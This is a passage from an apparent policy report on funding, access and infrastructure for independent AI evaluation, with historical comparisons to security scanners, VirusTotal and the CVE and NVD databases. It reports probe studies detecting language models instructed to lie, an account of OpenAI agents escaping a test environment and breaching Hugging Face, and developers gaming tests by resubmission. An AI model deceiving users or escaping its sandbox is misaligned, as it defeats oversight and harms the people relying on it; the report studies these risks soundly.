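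These shortcuts suit a customer choosing between agents better than an auditor looking for danger. The customer can drop the tasks that almost every model fails, but the auditor may care most about them, since the first model to complete one could be the first that helps with a serious attack.

### Experts and repairs

Human work can cost as much as computing. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, which would cost about $130,000 if pay and overheads came to $250,000 a year per person. A more thorough audit would take longer. Brundage and colleagues expect level 1 audits to last from a few weeks to a few months, and level 3 audits to require several years and many subcontractors.

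Judge models can't yet do all of this work. In the 2025 joint test, two judge models disagreed with human reviewers about whether an agent had behaved safely in about 23% and 28% of cases, and they were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages. The test ran two agents on about 1,500 tasks, producing about 3,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 500 hours. The reviewers also had to know languages such as Kiswahili and Telugu.

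Somebody also has to maintain the test machines. On two of HAL's benchmarks, roughly 40% of runs had errors in the test environment. In the joint test's cybersecurity tasks, two models ran into faults in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. HAL has paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability, so even a well-known open project may not be able to do both at once.

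### What can an auditor use instead of access?

An auditor with little access to a model might make up for it with more queries or better analysis. Goyal and colleagues measured how far this works, using small neural networks called probes as the auditors. One resource could replace another where different combinations of access, queries and probe size gave equally good audits.

**Fairness.** The probes had to estimate the gap between a model's average predicted probabilities for two groups. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which any auditor can collect.

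**Substituted answers.** Here the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input, chosen to make the answer look plausible. The score was the chance that a probe would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 1,500 small classifiers, probes that saw only the final prediction scored about 0.5 however many queries they had, so spending more on queries could not make up for the lack of access. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

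The third experiment tested whether probes could detect lies in transcripts from four open-weight language models made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models were sometimes told to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Deeper layers added almost nothing, except for the Mistral model.

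An auditor negotiating with a lab could use the last result to ask for one layer instead of the whole model. But the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, and for one kind of lie the probes for two models did no better than guessing. More training data often made this worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie.

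The researchers also knew which answers were lies and could see every layer of the model, whereas an auditor of a closed model usually has neither advantage. "Compute" here means the size of the probe, which never exceeded a few hundred thousand parameters and would fit on a laptop. The results therefore don't show what an auditor gains from spending another $10,000 on a long agent test.

### Twelve African projects

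Adan and colleagues studied who controls these resources, using a framework they call PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence). They searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, assessed 47 sources in detail and selected 12 projects. Three researchers classified each project separately, then settled their disagreements.

In four projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design, while Africans supplied data, translations or some of the tasks. In five, Africans designed the work but did not control the infrastructure needed to run or continue it. Two of these five were reviews that ran no models. In the other three projects, Africans led the design and had at least partial control of the infrastructure.

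No evaluator with design authority alone was more than partially independent, but Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions. The individual cases are more informative than the overall pattern.

Only two projects reached high independence, and neither needed a large computing budget. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on powerful chips to study speech recognition. The South African SAfriSenti project used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers to label the emotional tone of tweets. A less independent study, of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries, ran on a single consumer graphics card in Spain. African hospitals could probably have obtained such a card, but they had no part in the study's design or analysis.

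Sunbird's high rating also depends on counting grants as the evaluator's own resource. Adan and colleagues count grants this way, but not a company's credits, because a funder can't withdraw a grant at will during the funded period. If they counted neither, on the grounds that both run out, SAfriSenti would probably be the only project left with high independence.

### Who ran the models in the joint tests

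To find out whether a shortage of money explained the pattern, Adan and colleagues then looked at the three joint tests that the international network of government institutes had published. Singapore and the United Kingdom have documented roles in all three tests, and the other eight institutes each have documented roles in two. The table shows the number of tests in which each institute did each kind of work.

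| Institutes | Ran models | Led all or part | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | All three tests | All three tests | All three tests |
| Australia | Two tests | None documented | Two tests |
| Japan and the United States | One test each | One test each | One test each |
| France | One test | None documented | Two tests |
| South Korea | One test | None documented | One test |
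| EU AI Office | One test | None documented | None documented |
| Kenya | None documented | None documented | One test |
| Canada | None documented | None documented | None documented |

Canada, a rich country, has no documented runs either, so money can't be the whole explanation. Canada may have chosen to specialise in translation and analysis, and Kenya may have done the same. The first report also named only its three leaders, so some roles may have gone unreported.

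In the third test, Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks in the original English set (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform, Moonshot, and wrote the guides reviewers used to mark the answers. France and South Korea also ran variations. Kenya's tasks added risks that its researchers considered important, but no published record gives Kenya the right to rerun them on next year's models. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test.

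### Five sources of money

Every source of funding can end, though for different reasons.

| Source | Example | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Hewlett Foundation for Sunbird, METR for MirrorCode | The grant period finishes or the funder's priorities change |
| Lab credits | OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for researchers | The credits run out, or the company refuses a new application |
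| Customer fees | A developer hires an auditor | The customer chooses a gentler auditor or stops commissioning audits |
| Pooled industry money | The proposed AI Assessment Fund | Companies leave the fund or invest less in AI |
| Taxes | CAISI and AISI | A government cuts the budget or changes the institute's task |

Grants give an auditor the most freedom while they last, but they rarely pay for work that has to continue for years. None of the 12 African projects had its own permanent computing, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, combined five short-term funding sources. This gave it some protection against losing any one source, but each required a separate application.

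Credits are useful for a single study, particularly when the company providing them also owns the model. Adan and colleagues found no programme that renewed access automatically, and none of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish. An auditor planning to test every new release would need to budget for the full price in case the next application for credits fails.

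Customer fees can pay for a permanent staff, but the customer is often the company under audit. In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie compare this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

Their alternative is an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated in July 2025 at $10 million to $50 million. A $10 million contribution would match CAISI's entire annual budget. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period.

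With the fund, companies would no longer pay their auditors directly. But under the proposal, the companies' industry body would help set up the fund, and nothing would require them to keep paying into it. If several left after a critical report, the remaining members might press for milder reports. The fund could also become the only important customer for many assessors, who would then have to please whoever runs it. A levy required by law would be harder for companies to stop paying, but lawmakers could still repeal it or spend the money on something else.

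Tax funding suits work that no customer wants to buy, such as maintaining free software or testing a model whose developer would rather avoid scrutiny. It also exposes the work to politics, as CAISI's reported pause in publishing showed. An auditor that needs to operate for ten years should probably combine public money or a compulsory levy with grants, and avoid depending on any single lab's credits.

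### When the software itself is attacked

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source package that lets a program call many companies' models in the same way. The added code stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. Attackers had tampered with ordinary open-source software before, as in the xz case of 2024. An auditor's computer is a valuable target because it may hold unpublished test questions and keys to several labs' APIs. Open code makes such tampering easier to find, but only if someone checks each new version before auditors install it.

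A hosted service could have reduced the harm. Its security staff could test updates before using them, and after an attack they could replace every stolen key at once. A university group with no security engineer might take days to notice the attack. But a host that installed a malicious version could expose all its customers' keys and questions.

Suppose 100 auditors each have a 5% chance of installing a bad update that exposes their secrets. On average, five of them will lose their secrets. If they all move to a careful host with a 1% chance of installing the update, the average falls to one, but if the host fails, all 100 may lose their secrets on the same day. The lower average is probably worth that risk for ordinary test data, but the possibility of losing everything at once matters more for a national collection of cyberattack tasks.

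Hosts also face attacks that don't involve a bad package. Goyal and colleagues recount that the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face had first escaped from a test environment. Auditors can limit the damage, whether they host their own tools or pay someone else, by using a separate key with a spending limit for each project, delaying routine updates for a few days, and keeping questions they don't yet need on a computer with no internet connection.

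## What happened to open-source security scanners and attack tools?

People in computer security have shared testing tools for more than thirty years. Vulnerability scanners check computers for known weaknesses, much as a harness checks a model for known kinds of failure. Attack tools exploit those weaknesses, which honest users do only with the owner's permission. Some of these tools are free, others are commercial products or hosted services, and at least one well-known scanner began as open source and later became closed source.

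### SATAN, the free scanner that alarmed the press

On 5 April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN. It scanned computers over a network for known weaknesses in services such as file sharing and email, and listed what it found with pointers to the fixes. Anyone could download it, modify it and run it against a stranger's network.

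Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), a sympathetic history sponsored by a free-speech group, collects alarmed reactions to SATAN's release. One analyst compared it to mailing automatic rifles to random addresses. Donn Parker, a veteran security expert, expected the internet to be "completely wrecked". Farmer also lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over the program. In *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), he said the company would let him give SATAN to its customers, turn it into a company product or drop it, and that he left instead, but The Independent reported that the company fired him.

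The CERT Coordination Center (1995), which handles reports of internet break-ins, gave a calmer warning after its staff examined a pre-release copy of SATAN. They wrote that the weaknesses it scanned for were not new, but that an easy-to-use, widely available tool increased the threat to sites that had not fixed them. They also listed the weaknesses and defences so administrators could prepare. In their release notes, Venema and Farmer acknowledged that people could misuse SATAN but pointed out that intruders already had more powerful tools.

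SATAN had more than 10,000 downloads within a few weeks of its release. In *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, Klaus (1995) joked that the internet had survived. He thought the program was too big and awkward for most intruders, partly because it needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time. But he was writing only two days after the release, and he advertised his own competing scanner, ISS, in the same message.

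Howard's *Security Incidents on the Internet* (1998) provides better evidence by reconstructing 4,299 incidents reported to CERT from 1989 to 1995. Reports had grown by 41% to 62% a year but fell slightly in 1995. Scanners appear in only 2.6% of the incidents. Howard warns against relying on such figures, because one incident might be a failed login and another a break-in lasting months, and only 18% of the records mention any tool. Of that 18%, about one in seven mention a scanner.

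SATAN caused no visible surge in attacks, but intruders did use free scanners. The CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:02* (September 1995) reported that intruders were scanning large blocks of internet addresses with Klaus's ISS and had taken full control of many computers as a result.

The release also did less for security than its authors had hoped. In late 1996, Farmer surveyed about 2,200 computers, most of them running prominent websites for organizations such as banks, newspapers and government bodies. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) reports serious potential weaknesses in nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites, about twice the rate among randomly chosen computers. Farmer looked only for widely known problems, and the owners could have found many of them with SATAN, which had been free for more than a year and a half.

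Attackers already knew about these weaknesses, and many defenders didn't fix them. Anyone thinking of publishing a set of prompts for breaking a model's safeguards should consider how much it would add to what attackers can already do, and whether anyone will fix the weaknesses it exposes. Giving an early copy to the people who would have to make the fixes, as Farmer and Venema did with CERT, has little downside.

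Pessimists Archive compares SATAN with Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. The comparison is weak because SATAN found only published flaws, while Mythos can find new ones that nobody has had a chance to fix.

### Nessus closes its code

A scanner consists mainly of an engine and a set of plugins. The engine runs the plugins, each of which tests for a particular weakness, much as a harness runs test items. The engine can go years without major changes, but people constantly discover new weaknesses, so a scanner with old plugins soon misses weaknesses that attackers are using.

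Renaud Deraison started the Nessus scanner in 1998 under the GPL, an open-source licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. In 2002 he co-founded Tenable, a company based on the scanner. By early 2005 Tenable was charging $1,200 a year for immediate access to its new plugins, while other registered users got them free after seven days. Deraison (2005) defended this on a mailing list, saying that Tenable had written more than 80% of the previous year's new plugins, that competitors were using them, and that reacting quickly to new weaknesses required full-time staff.

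That October, Tenable announced that the engine of Nessus 3 would be closed source too, though still free of charge. *Nessus security tool closes its source* (LeMay, 2005) quotes Deraison's two main reasons, which were that other companies were selling or renting machines that ran Nessus and that hardly anyone outside Tenable had improved the engine in six years. Deraison estimated that 75,000 organisations used the scanner.

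His complaint about contributors applied to the engine, but not to all the software around it. According to Greenbone, the German company that now develops the successor to the open version, its founders' earlier firms were already working on client software for Nessus. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) paid for most of that work.

In *Nessus closes source => How to help open source projects*, Fyodor (2005), who wrote the network scanner Nmap, took no position on Tenable's decision to close Nessus's source but thought Deraison had a point about contributors. He argued that open projects could compete with large paid teams only if hundreds or thousands of volunteers each did a little. He kept Nmap under the GPL.

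### OpenVAS and the missing tests

LinuxSecurity's *Nessus fork emerges* reports that Tim Brown, a British penetration tester (someone hired to break into systems to find their weaknesses), launched a fork of Nessus within five days of the announcement. The fork later became OpenVAS, the only one of several that stayed active.

Building a reliable supply of tests took years, although copying the code had taken only days. By Greenbone's account, the project did little more than tidy up in 2006 and 2007. Greenbone started in late 2008 and worked with two other companies, Secpod in India and Security Space in Canada, to produce new tests regularly. They first had to delete several thousand old tests whose licences were unclear or incompatible. Tenable, meanwhile, had more than 20,000 plugins, according to a company letter reproduced in *Tenable alters Nessus plug-in licensing. Still not Open*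 (2008).

Greenbone then ran into the same problem as Tenable. Other companies sold products built on its scanner and tests, and only a minority of them contributed anything or properly followed the licence. In 2017 Greenbone kept its code open but stopped adding tests for enterprise products to the free feed.

| Scanner and period | What free users received | What paying users received |
|---|---|---|
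| Nessus, 2005 | Tenable's tests after seven days, and volunteers' tests at once | All tests at once |
| OpenVAS, before September 2017 | New tests after 14 days | New tests without the delay |
| OpenVAS, since September 2017 | Daily updates, but no new tests for enterprise products | Daily updates with all tests |

Greenbone now lists Microsoft Exchange and equipment from Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the products that only its paid feed covers. For a large organisation that depends on these products, a permanent gap in the free feed matters more than a two-week delay.

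The German government has supported both the free scanner and the commercial product. According to BSI's *Open Vulnerability Assessment system (OpenVAS)*, the agency supported the scanner's development, which helped bring many features and tests from the commercial product into the free one. The agency also signed a framework contract for the federal administration covering Greenbone's commercial scanners, which have the larger feed. A government that wants to keep a forked AI testing tool supplied with new questions could likewise give grants and be a regular customer.

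### Metasploit's free core

Metasploit is a collection of ready-made attacks that a tester can run to check whether a weakness really lets an intruder in. H. D. Moore released it in 2003, and the security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009. Its core, the Metasploit Framework, is still open source. Its licence is more permissive than the GPL and lets other companies build and sell closed products based on the code.

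Rapid7 sells a closed product, Metasploit Pro, which adds automation, reports and a web interface to the Framework. Independent researchers and students can use the Framework for free, and companies pay for Pro to save their staff time. Outsiders also contribute attacks to the Framework, which makes Pro more useful. If Rapid7 neglected the Framework, it would damage its own paid product. Moore has since left the company, but the Framework is still under active development, with a new release in November 2026.

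Both defenders and attackers use Metasploit. Penetration testers learn it as a standard tool, and companies use it to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. In 2020, the security company Recorded Future identified more than 10,000 servers controlling malware or hacking tools, and about a tenth of them ran Metasploit. Some of those servers probably belonged to penetration testers, whose servers can look just like criminals' from outside. The count may also miss attackers who disguise their servers.

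Published attack code also appears to help predict which flaws attackers will use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a given flaw, includes among its inputs whether Metasploit has an attack for it. This doesn't prove that publication causes attacks, since Metasploit's contributors tend to choose flaws that attackers would want to use anyway. The available figures show that criminals use Metasploit, but not whether they would do much less harm without it.

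The best sign that a company will keep offering a free version of its AI testing tool is a paid product that depends on the free version. This applies to Promptfoo, which OpenAI agreed to buy. Metasploit's users have less reason than Promptfoo's to worry about bias, because Metasploit's owner, Rapid7, doesn't make most of the software they test.

### VirusTotal and what uploaders reveal

VirusTotal is a hosted service that checks files and web addresses with antivirus products from dozens of companies and shows each product's result. The Spanish company Hispasec launched it in 2004, and Google bought it in 2012. It is free for ordinary users, while security companies and other customers pay for more searches and data.

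Uploading a file to VirusTotal's public service also shares it. Antivirus companies receive samples that their products missed, and paying customers can search for uploaded files and download them. This sharing improves everyone's defences, but an employee who uploads a suspicious contract may be giving it to strangers. In June 2023, a VirusTotal employee accidentally uploaded a list of the company's customers. The company removed the file within an hour, but journalists obtained a copy with about 5,600 names, including those of people at intelligence agencies.

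Attackers can use such a service to check whether antivirus products recognise their malware before they send it to anyone. In 2014 the researcher Brandon Dixon described watching several hacking groups, apparently including state-backed ones, do this on VirusTotal. But defenders may also receive files uploaded there, so criminals set up private scanning services that promised not to share anything. In 2018 a US court sentenced an operator of one of them, Scan4You, to 14 years in prison.

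A hosted evaluation service would need to keep auditors' unpublished test questions private, because they become less useful once shared with every lab. Virus samples are different, since sharing a malicious file with every antivirus company makes those companies' users safer. Labs could also submit version after version of a model to the service until one passes, as malware writers do with VirusTotal and as Chatbot Arena's private testing allowed.

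VirusTotal also had companies that used others' work without contributing. Some newer security firms paid for its antivirus results but had not added their own scanners to the public service. In May 2016 VirusTotal announced that companies would have to contribute a scanner to get those results. New scanners also needed a certification or independent review that met the standards of an industry testing body. CrowdStrike, one of the newer firms, added its scanner that August.

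Tenable and Greenbone had responded to a similar problem by closing code or withholding tests. VirusTotal controlled its service, so it could instead require users to contribute in order to get access. An AI evaluation host could do the same, for example by giving detailed results only to labs that let it publish their scores. The arrangement depends on the host treating members fairly, because members who disagree with the rules can't fork the service.

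### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most Linux systems, depended for years on one volunteer, Lasse Collin. By 2022 users were complaining about slow progress, and Collin had said his health limited what he could do. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful improvements, and over about two years gained Collin's trust and permission to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected computers.

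Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it by accident when he noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ Utils. He announced the discovery on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release and before the most widely used stable versions of Linux had adopted it.

People who favour open code can point out that Freund didn't work on XZ Utils and needed nobody's permission to investigate. If the program had been closed, he could have reported slow logins but would have had to rely on its owner to find the cause. Sceptics can answer that an attacker gained control by exploiting one tired volunteer, and that ordinary code review didn't catch the backdoor. Part of the malicious code was in the published packages but not in the public repository, so even a careful reader of the repository would have missed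 that part.

Both arguments are right, and both support paying people to maintain open software. Auditors who depend on a small evaluation package could fund a second maintainer and build the package themselves from the public source. These steps would make an attack like the one on XZ Utils harder, although a patient attacker might still become the second maintainer.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

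The comparison works best for the software around a model. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, considered finding flaws in AI very similar to finding them in other software. Ellis has a commercial interest in saying so, because Bugcrowd runs programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, but the similarity is real for flaws such as a badly protected password in a scaffold.

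Testing the model itself is different, because contamination can ruin a published set of test questions by letting a model pass without anyone repairing a flaw. When a security scanner finds an outdated mail server, the owner installs the update and scans again to check that the weakness is gone. Knowing the test in advance usually doesn't matter, because the normal way to pass is to repair the flaw, so a published scanner plugin remains useful for years. Some checks only read a program's version number, which can be misleading, and Greenbone gives a higher reliability rating to tests that send a harmless attack and watch the response.

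A model's failures are also less predictable than most of the flaws that scanners look for. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of a certain kind of prompt, it has about a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 such prompts. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told the workshop that it is also hard to identify exactly what harm an AI system causes and how, which makes the harm difficult to fix. Retraining may change other behaviour too, so the auditor has to repeat tests that the model has already passed.

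AI auditors also depend more on permission than users of security scanners do. Farmer surveyed computers in 1996 without asking their owners, partly because he expected few to agree. Most of the specialists Garfinkel consulted for *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* (1996) thought the survey was legal, though Farmer was nervous about it. An organisation can also scan the software on its own computers without involving the vendor, whereas the auditor of a closed model needs the developer's continued cooperation.

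The laws and customs that protect security researchers don't yet fully cover AI. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the workshop that existing legal protections for security testing need to explicitly cover tests for discrimination and harmful output. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had worked as a penetration tester under clear rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. He found no such rules for AI, where a flaw in one model's API can affect every company that builds products on it.

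Fixes for AI models can be easier to distribute, however. The weaknesses that SATAN looked for persisted because thousands of administrators each had to fix their own computers. The developer of a closed model can change it for every customer at once, so a flaw that an auditor reports privately is more likely to be fixed before attackers learn of it. Flaws in open-weight models can still persist, because the developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone delete the copies they already have.

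## How have public vulnerability databases and product testing bodies fared?

A scanner's report is easier to act on if everyone uses the same name for a flaw. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, has supplied those names. CVE-2017-0144, for example, is a Windows flaw that the WannaCry worm used to spread around the world in 2017.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Its analysts then add details that help people decide what to fix first, a step called enrichment. Many scanners read these details automatically.

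| | CVE list | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| What it provides | An identifier and a basic record for each publicly known flaw | Severity scores, types of flaw, references and affected products |
| Who pays | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US government | NIST, with about half the money coming from CISA until 2023 |
| Who runs it | MITRE, a nonprofit, under a CISA contract | NIST |
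| Who does most of the work | More than 530 software companies, research groups and public agencies | Analysts employed by a contractor |

Both are free to use. NIST counted about 300,000 users of the NVD in the 30 days before 7 April 2026, who together downloaded an average of 22 terabytes a day.

### How the NVD fell behind

In February 2024, enrichment almost stopped because a contract had run out. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the problem back to January 2021, when a larger company bought NIST's contractor. The contract was reserved for small businesses, so the contractor could not compete for the next one. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022 but did not have a replacement until May 2024, and the new analysts were not fully trained until November.

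Money ran short at the same time. CISA had paid nearly $3.8 million towards the NVD in the 2023 budget year, about half of the database's funding, but did not renew the payment. The NIST manager in charge was unwilling to ask for more, and NIST's leaders moved money to the new contract only after enrichment had been stalled for more than a month.

NIST then promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The backlog was about 13,000 flaws at the start of June, and clearing it on time would have required analysts to process about 6,200 flaws a month. The inspectors estimated that a fully trained team working on nothing else could have processed about 5,300, and the actual team never processed more than 5,000. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000. Money alone doesn't explain the failure, because NIST had set a target beyond its capacity.

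The delays also affected the most urgent flaws. The inspectors looked at 226 flaws that attackers were known to be using and found that NIST had taken more than one working day to enrich 34% of them.

CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024, using the same contractor. NIST could have copied the results, but its system could not show who had supplied each piece of data, and NIST did not finish fixing this until March 2025. The inspectors found that the two agencies had duplicated work in at least 21,000 cases, costing NIST about $200,000.

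Two specialists independently rated the severity of each of 69 flaws under the published standard, and their full sets of ratings matched for only 8 flaws, or 12%. An AI model was similarly inconsistent. Exact matches are hard to achieve because the standard requires eight separate choices. Two people who agreed on each choice 77% of the time would agree on all eight only about 12% of the time. NIST also pointed out that its own analysts train for months and check each other's scores. Still, an AI auditor whose graders follow a detailed marking guide should expect some of the same disagreement.

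NIST accepted all the recommendations but called the draft report unfair. Its lawyers argued that the law requires NIST to score flaws in open-source software, and that CISA had duplicated NIST's work rather than the other way round. The inspectors replied that the law does not tell NIST how to run the database.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich, or add details to, every flaw in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) quotes NIST's explanation that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* reports that NIST now gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are using. NIST also stopped enriching flaws from before March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March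 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). This reduces NIST's workload, but anyone who still needs the missing details has to work them out or buy them from a company.

### The day CVE nearly stopped

The CVE list had its own contract problem on 15 April 2025, when MITRE confirmed that government funding for the list would run out the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that existing records would stay online but that MITRE would add no new ones after 16 April. CISA extended the contract late that night, as Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) recounts. The extension lasted 11 months.

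CISA later said that there had been "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue", which it had resolved in time. That may be true, but a late signature would have left users without new records just as a budget cut would have, and outsiders could not read the contract to judge which was more likely.

Several groups prepared alternatives:

- Members of the CVE Board, which advises the programme, set up the nonprofit CVE Foundation to look for a way to run the list without relying on one government.
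- Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering system called GCVE, as The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reports.
- The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched the European Vulnerability Database.
- The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep assigning them if MITRE stopped.

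None of the alternatives has replaced CVE. The European database still uses CVE numbers, and the CVE Foundation began to reconsider its plans once the funding looked safer. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract and that, according to its sources, CVE now has a protected line in CISA's budget. Before that, it had competed with other projects for leftover money.

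The contract is still secret. A board member has repeatedly asked to see it, but minutes of the CVE Board (2026) record that MITRE's secretariat could not provide it. One source, speaking to CSO Online, called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". The board therefore knows that the money should continue, but not how much there is or what MITRE must deliver for it.

Two House Democrats proposed putting CVE into law, with a 15-member board to set its policies. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that the proposal never reached a vote in the full House. Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose CISA office helped oversee CVE, welcomed legal recognition but warned that detailed rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports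 that by October she was leaving the agency.

### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

In May 2026, the Commerce Department's inspectors expected the year's total of new CVEs (publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities) to pass 60,000. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that it had passed 67,000 by mid-September. VulnCheck counted 100,222 on 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the following morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Attackers still use only about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities.

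The CVE list has kept up with this growth better than the NVD because hundreds of organisations assign CVE numbers, while the NVD sends everything through one small team of analysts. A company that finds ten times as many flaws in its own products can number them itself. CISA has also announced a pilot in which selected AI companies would number the flaws their models find.

More numbers don't guarantee better records, however. In September CISA published a plan to improve the records' quality, but *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the figures it would use to measure progress. NIST asked the public 30 questions about modernising the NVD, with answers due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

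### What one contract controls

CISA has promised to keep CVE data free and open. This protects existing records, since anyone can keep a copy, but does much less for new ones. If MITRE stopped and three groups took over, each might give the same flaw a different number, and defenders would have to match them up. Unlike a forked scanner, which can be useful to a single user, a numbering system is useful only if nearly everyone adopts it. A successor might also need a new name because, according to the CVE Program website, MITRE owns the CVE trademark.

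Funding and contracts contributed to both crises, though, while ownership played little part. The sums were small, yet losing CISA's $3.8 million helped disrupt a service used worldwide. Public bodies can reduce this risk cheaply by overlapping old and new contracts and publishing each contract's end date.

ENISA's plans would spread the risk further. In 2024 it became one of the organisations that assign CVE numbers, and since November 2025 it has supervised others in Europe. It now wants the same rank as CISA and MITRE. If it gets that rank, another public body with its own budget will have run part of the system before an emergency, which is more useful than a plan to build a replacement afterwards.

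### How the US tests cryptographic products

US federal agencies have to use officially validated cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the validation programme, but private laboratories do most of the testing. NIST accredits the laboratories, and companies choose and pay the ones that test their products.

Suppose a company wants to sell an encrypted storage device to a federal agency.

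1. **Choosing a laboratory.** The company defines the module, which is the part of the device that does the cryptography. It picks one of four security levels and hires an accredited laboratory.
2. **Requesting the questions.** The laboratory tells NIST's automated server which algorithms and key lengths the device supports. The server generates a set of inputs for them.
3. **Sending the answers.** The device processes the inputs and the laboratory returns the results. The server compares them with the correct results, and a pass earns a certificate for the algorithm.
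4. **Testing the rest of the module.** The laboratory checks, among other things, how the device creates, stores and erases its keys. At higher levels it also tests whether the device resists physical tampering.
5. **Official review.** The laboratory sends its report to the government reviewers, who may return questions for the laboratory and the company to answer.
6. **Certification.** The programme publishes a certificate, normally valid for five years. If the company later changes the module in a way that affects security, the laboratory has to assess it again.

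This arrangement combines all three kinds of infrastructure. The standards are public, and NIST has published code for its question server. NIST hosts the official server and offers a demonstration version for developers to practise on. The laboratories are private businesses, but officials make the final decision.

Practice does little harm because the server can always produce new questions. One common encryption method takes a 128-bit key and a 128-bit block of data, which allows 2²⁵⁶ different questions. Nobody can memorise the answers, so a product has to do the calculation correctly to pass. Most AI tests lack this advantage, because people have to write the questions and there may be no single correct answer for a server to calculate.

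Random inputs can still miss a rare fault. If a device gives the wrong result for one input in a million, 1,000 random inputs have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. The standard tests for this method also include a chain of 100,000 encryptions, each depending on earlier ones, which raises the chance to about 10%.

The server also can't detect which machine produced the answers. A dishonest company could run the questions through somebody else's correct software, much as an AI developer could submit a safer model than the one it sells. Part of the laboratory's job is to make sure the answers come from the product. The laboratory depends on the company's fee, which is a conflict of interest, but it could lose its accreditation if caught cheating, and government reviewers read its reports.

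The official review has been the slowest step. In 2023 and 2024, companies commonly waited more than a year after their laboratory submitted a report, and some waited nearly two. NIST publishes a list showing which stage each module has reached, so the delay is at least visible. In 2024 the programme introduced interim certificates, which involve a lighter review and last two years. NIST has also been working to automate more of the process.

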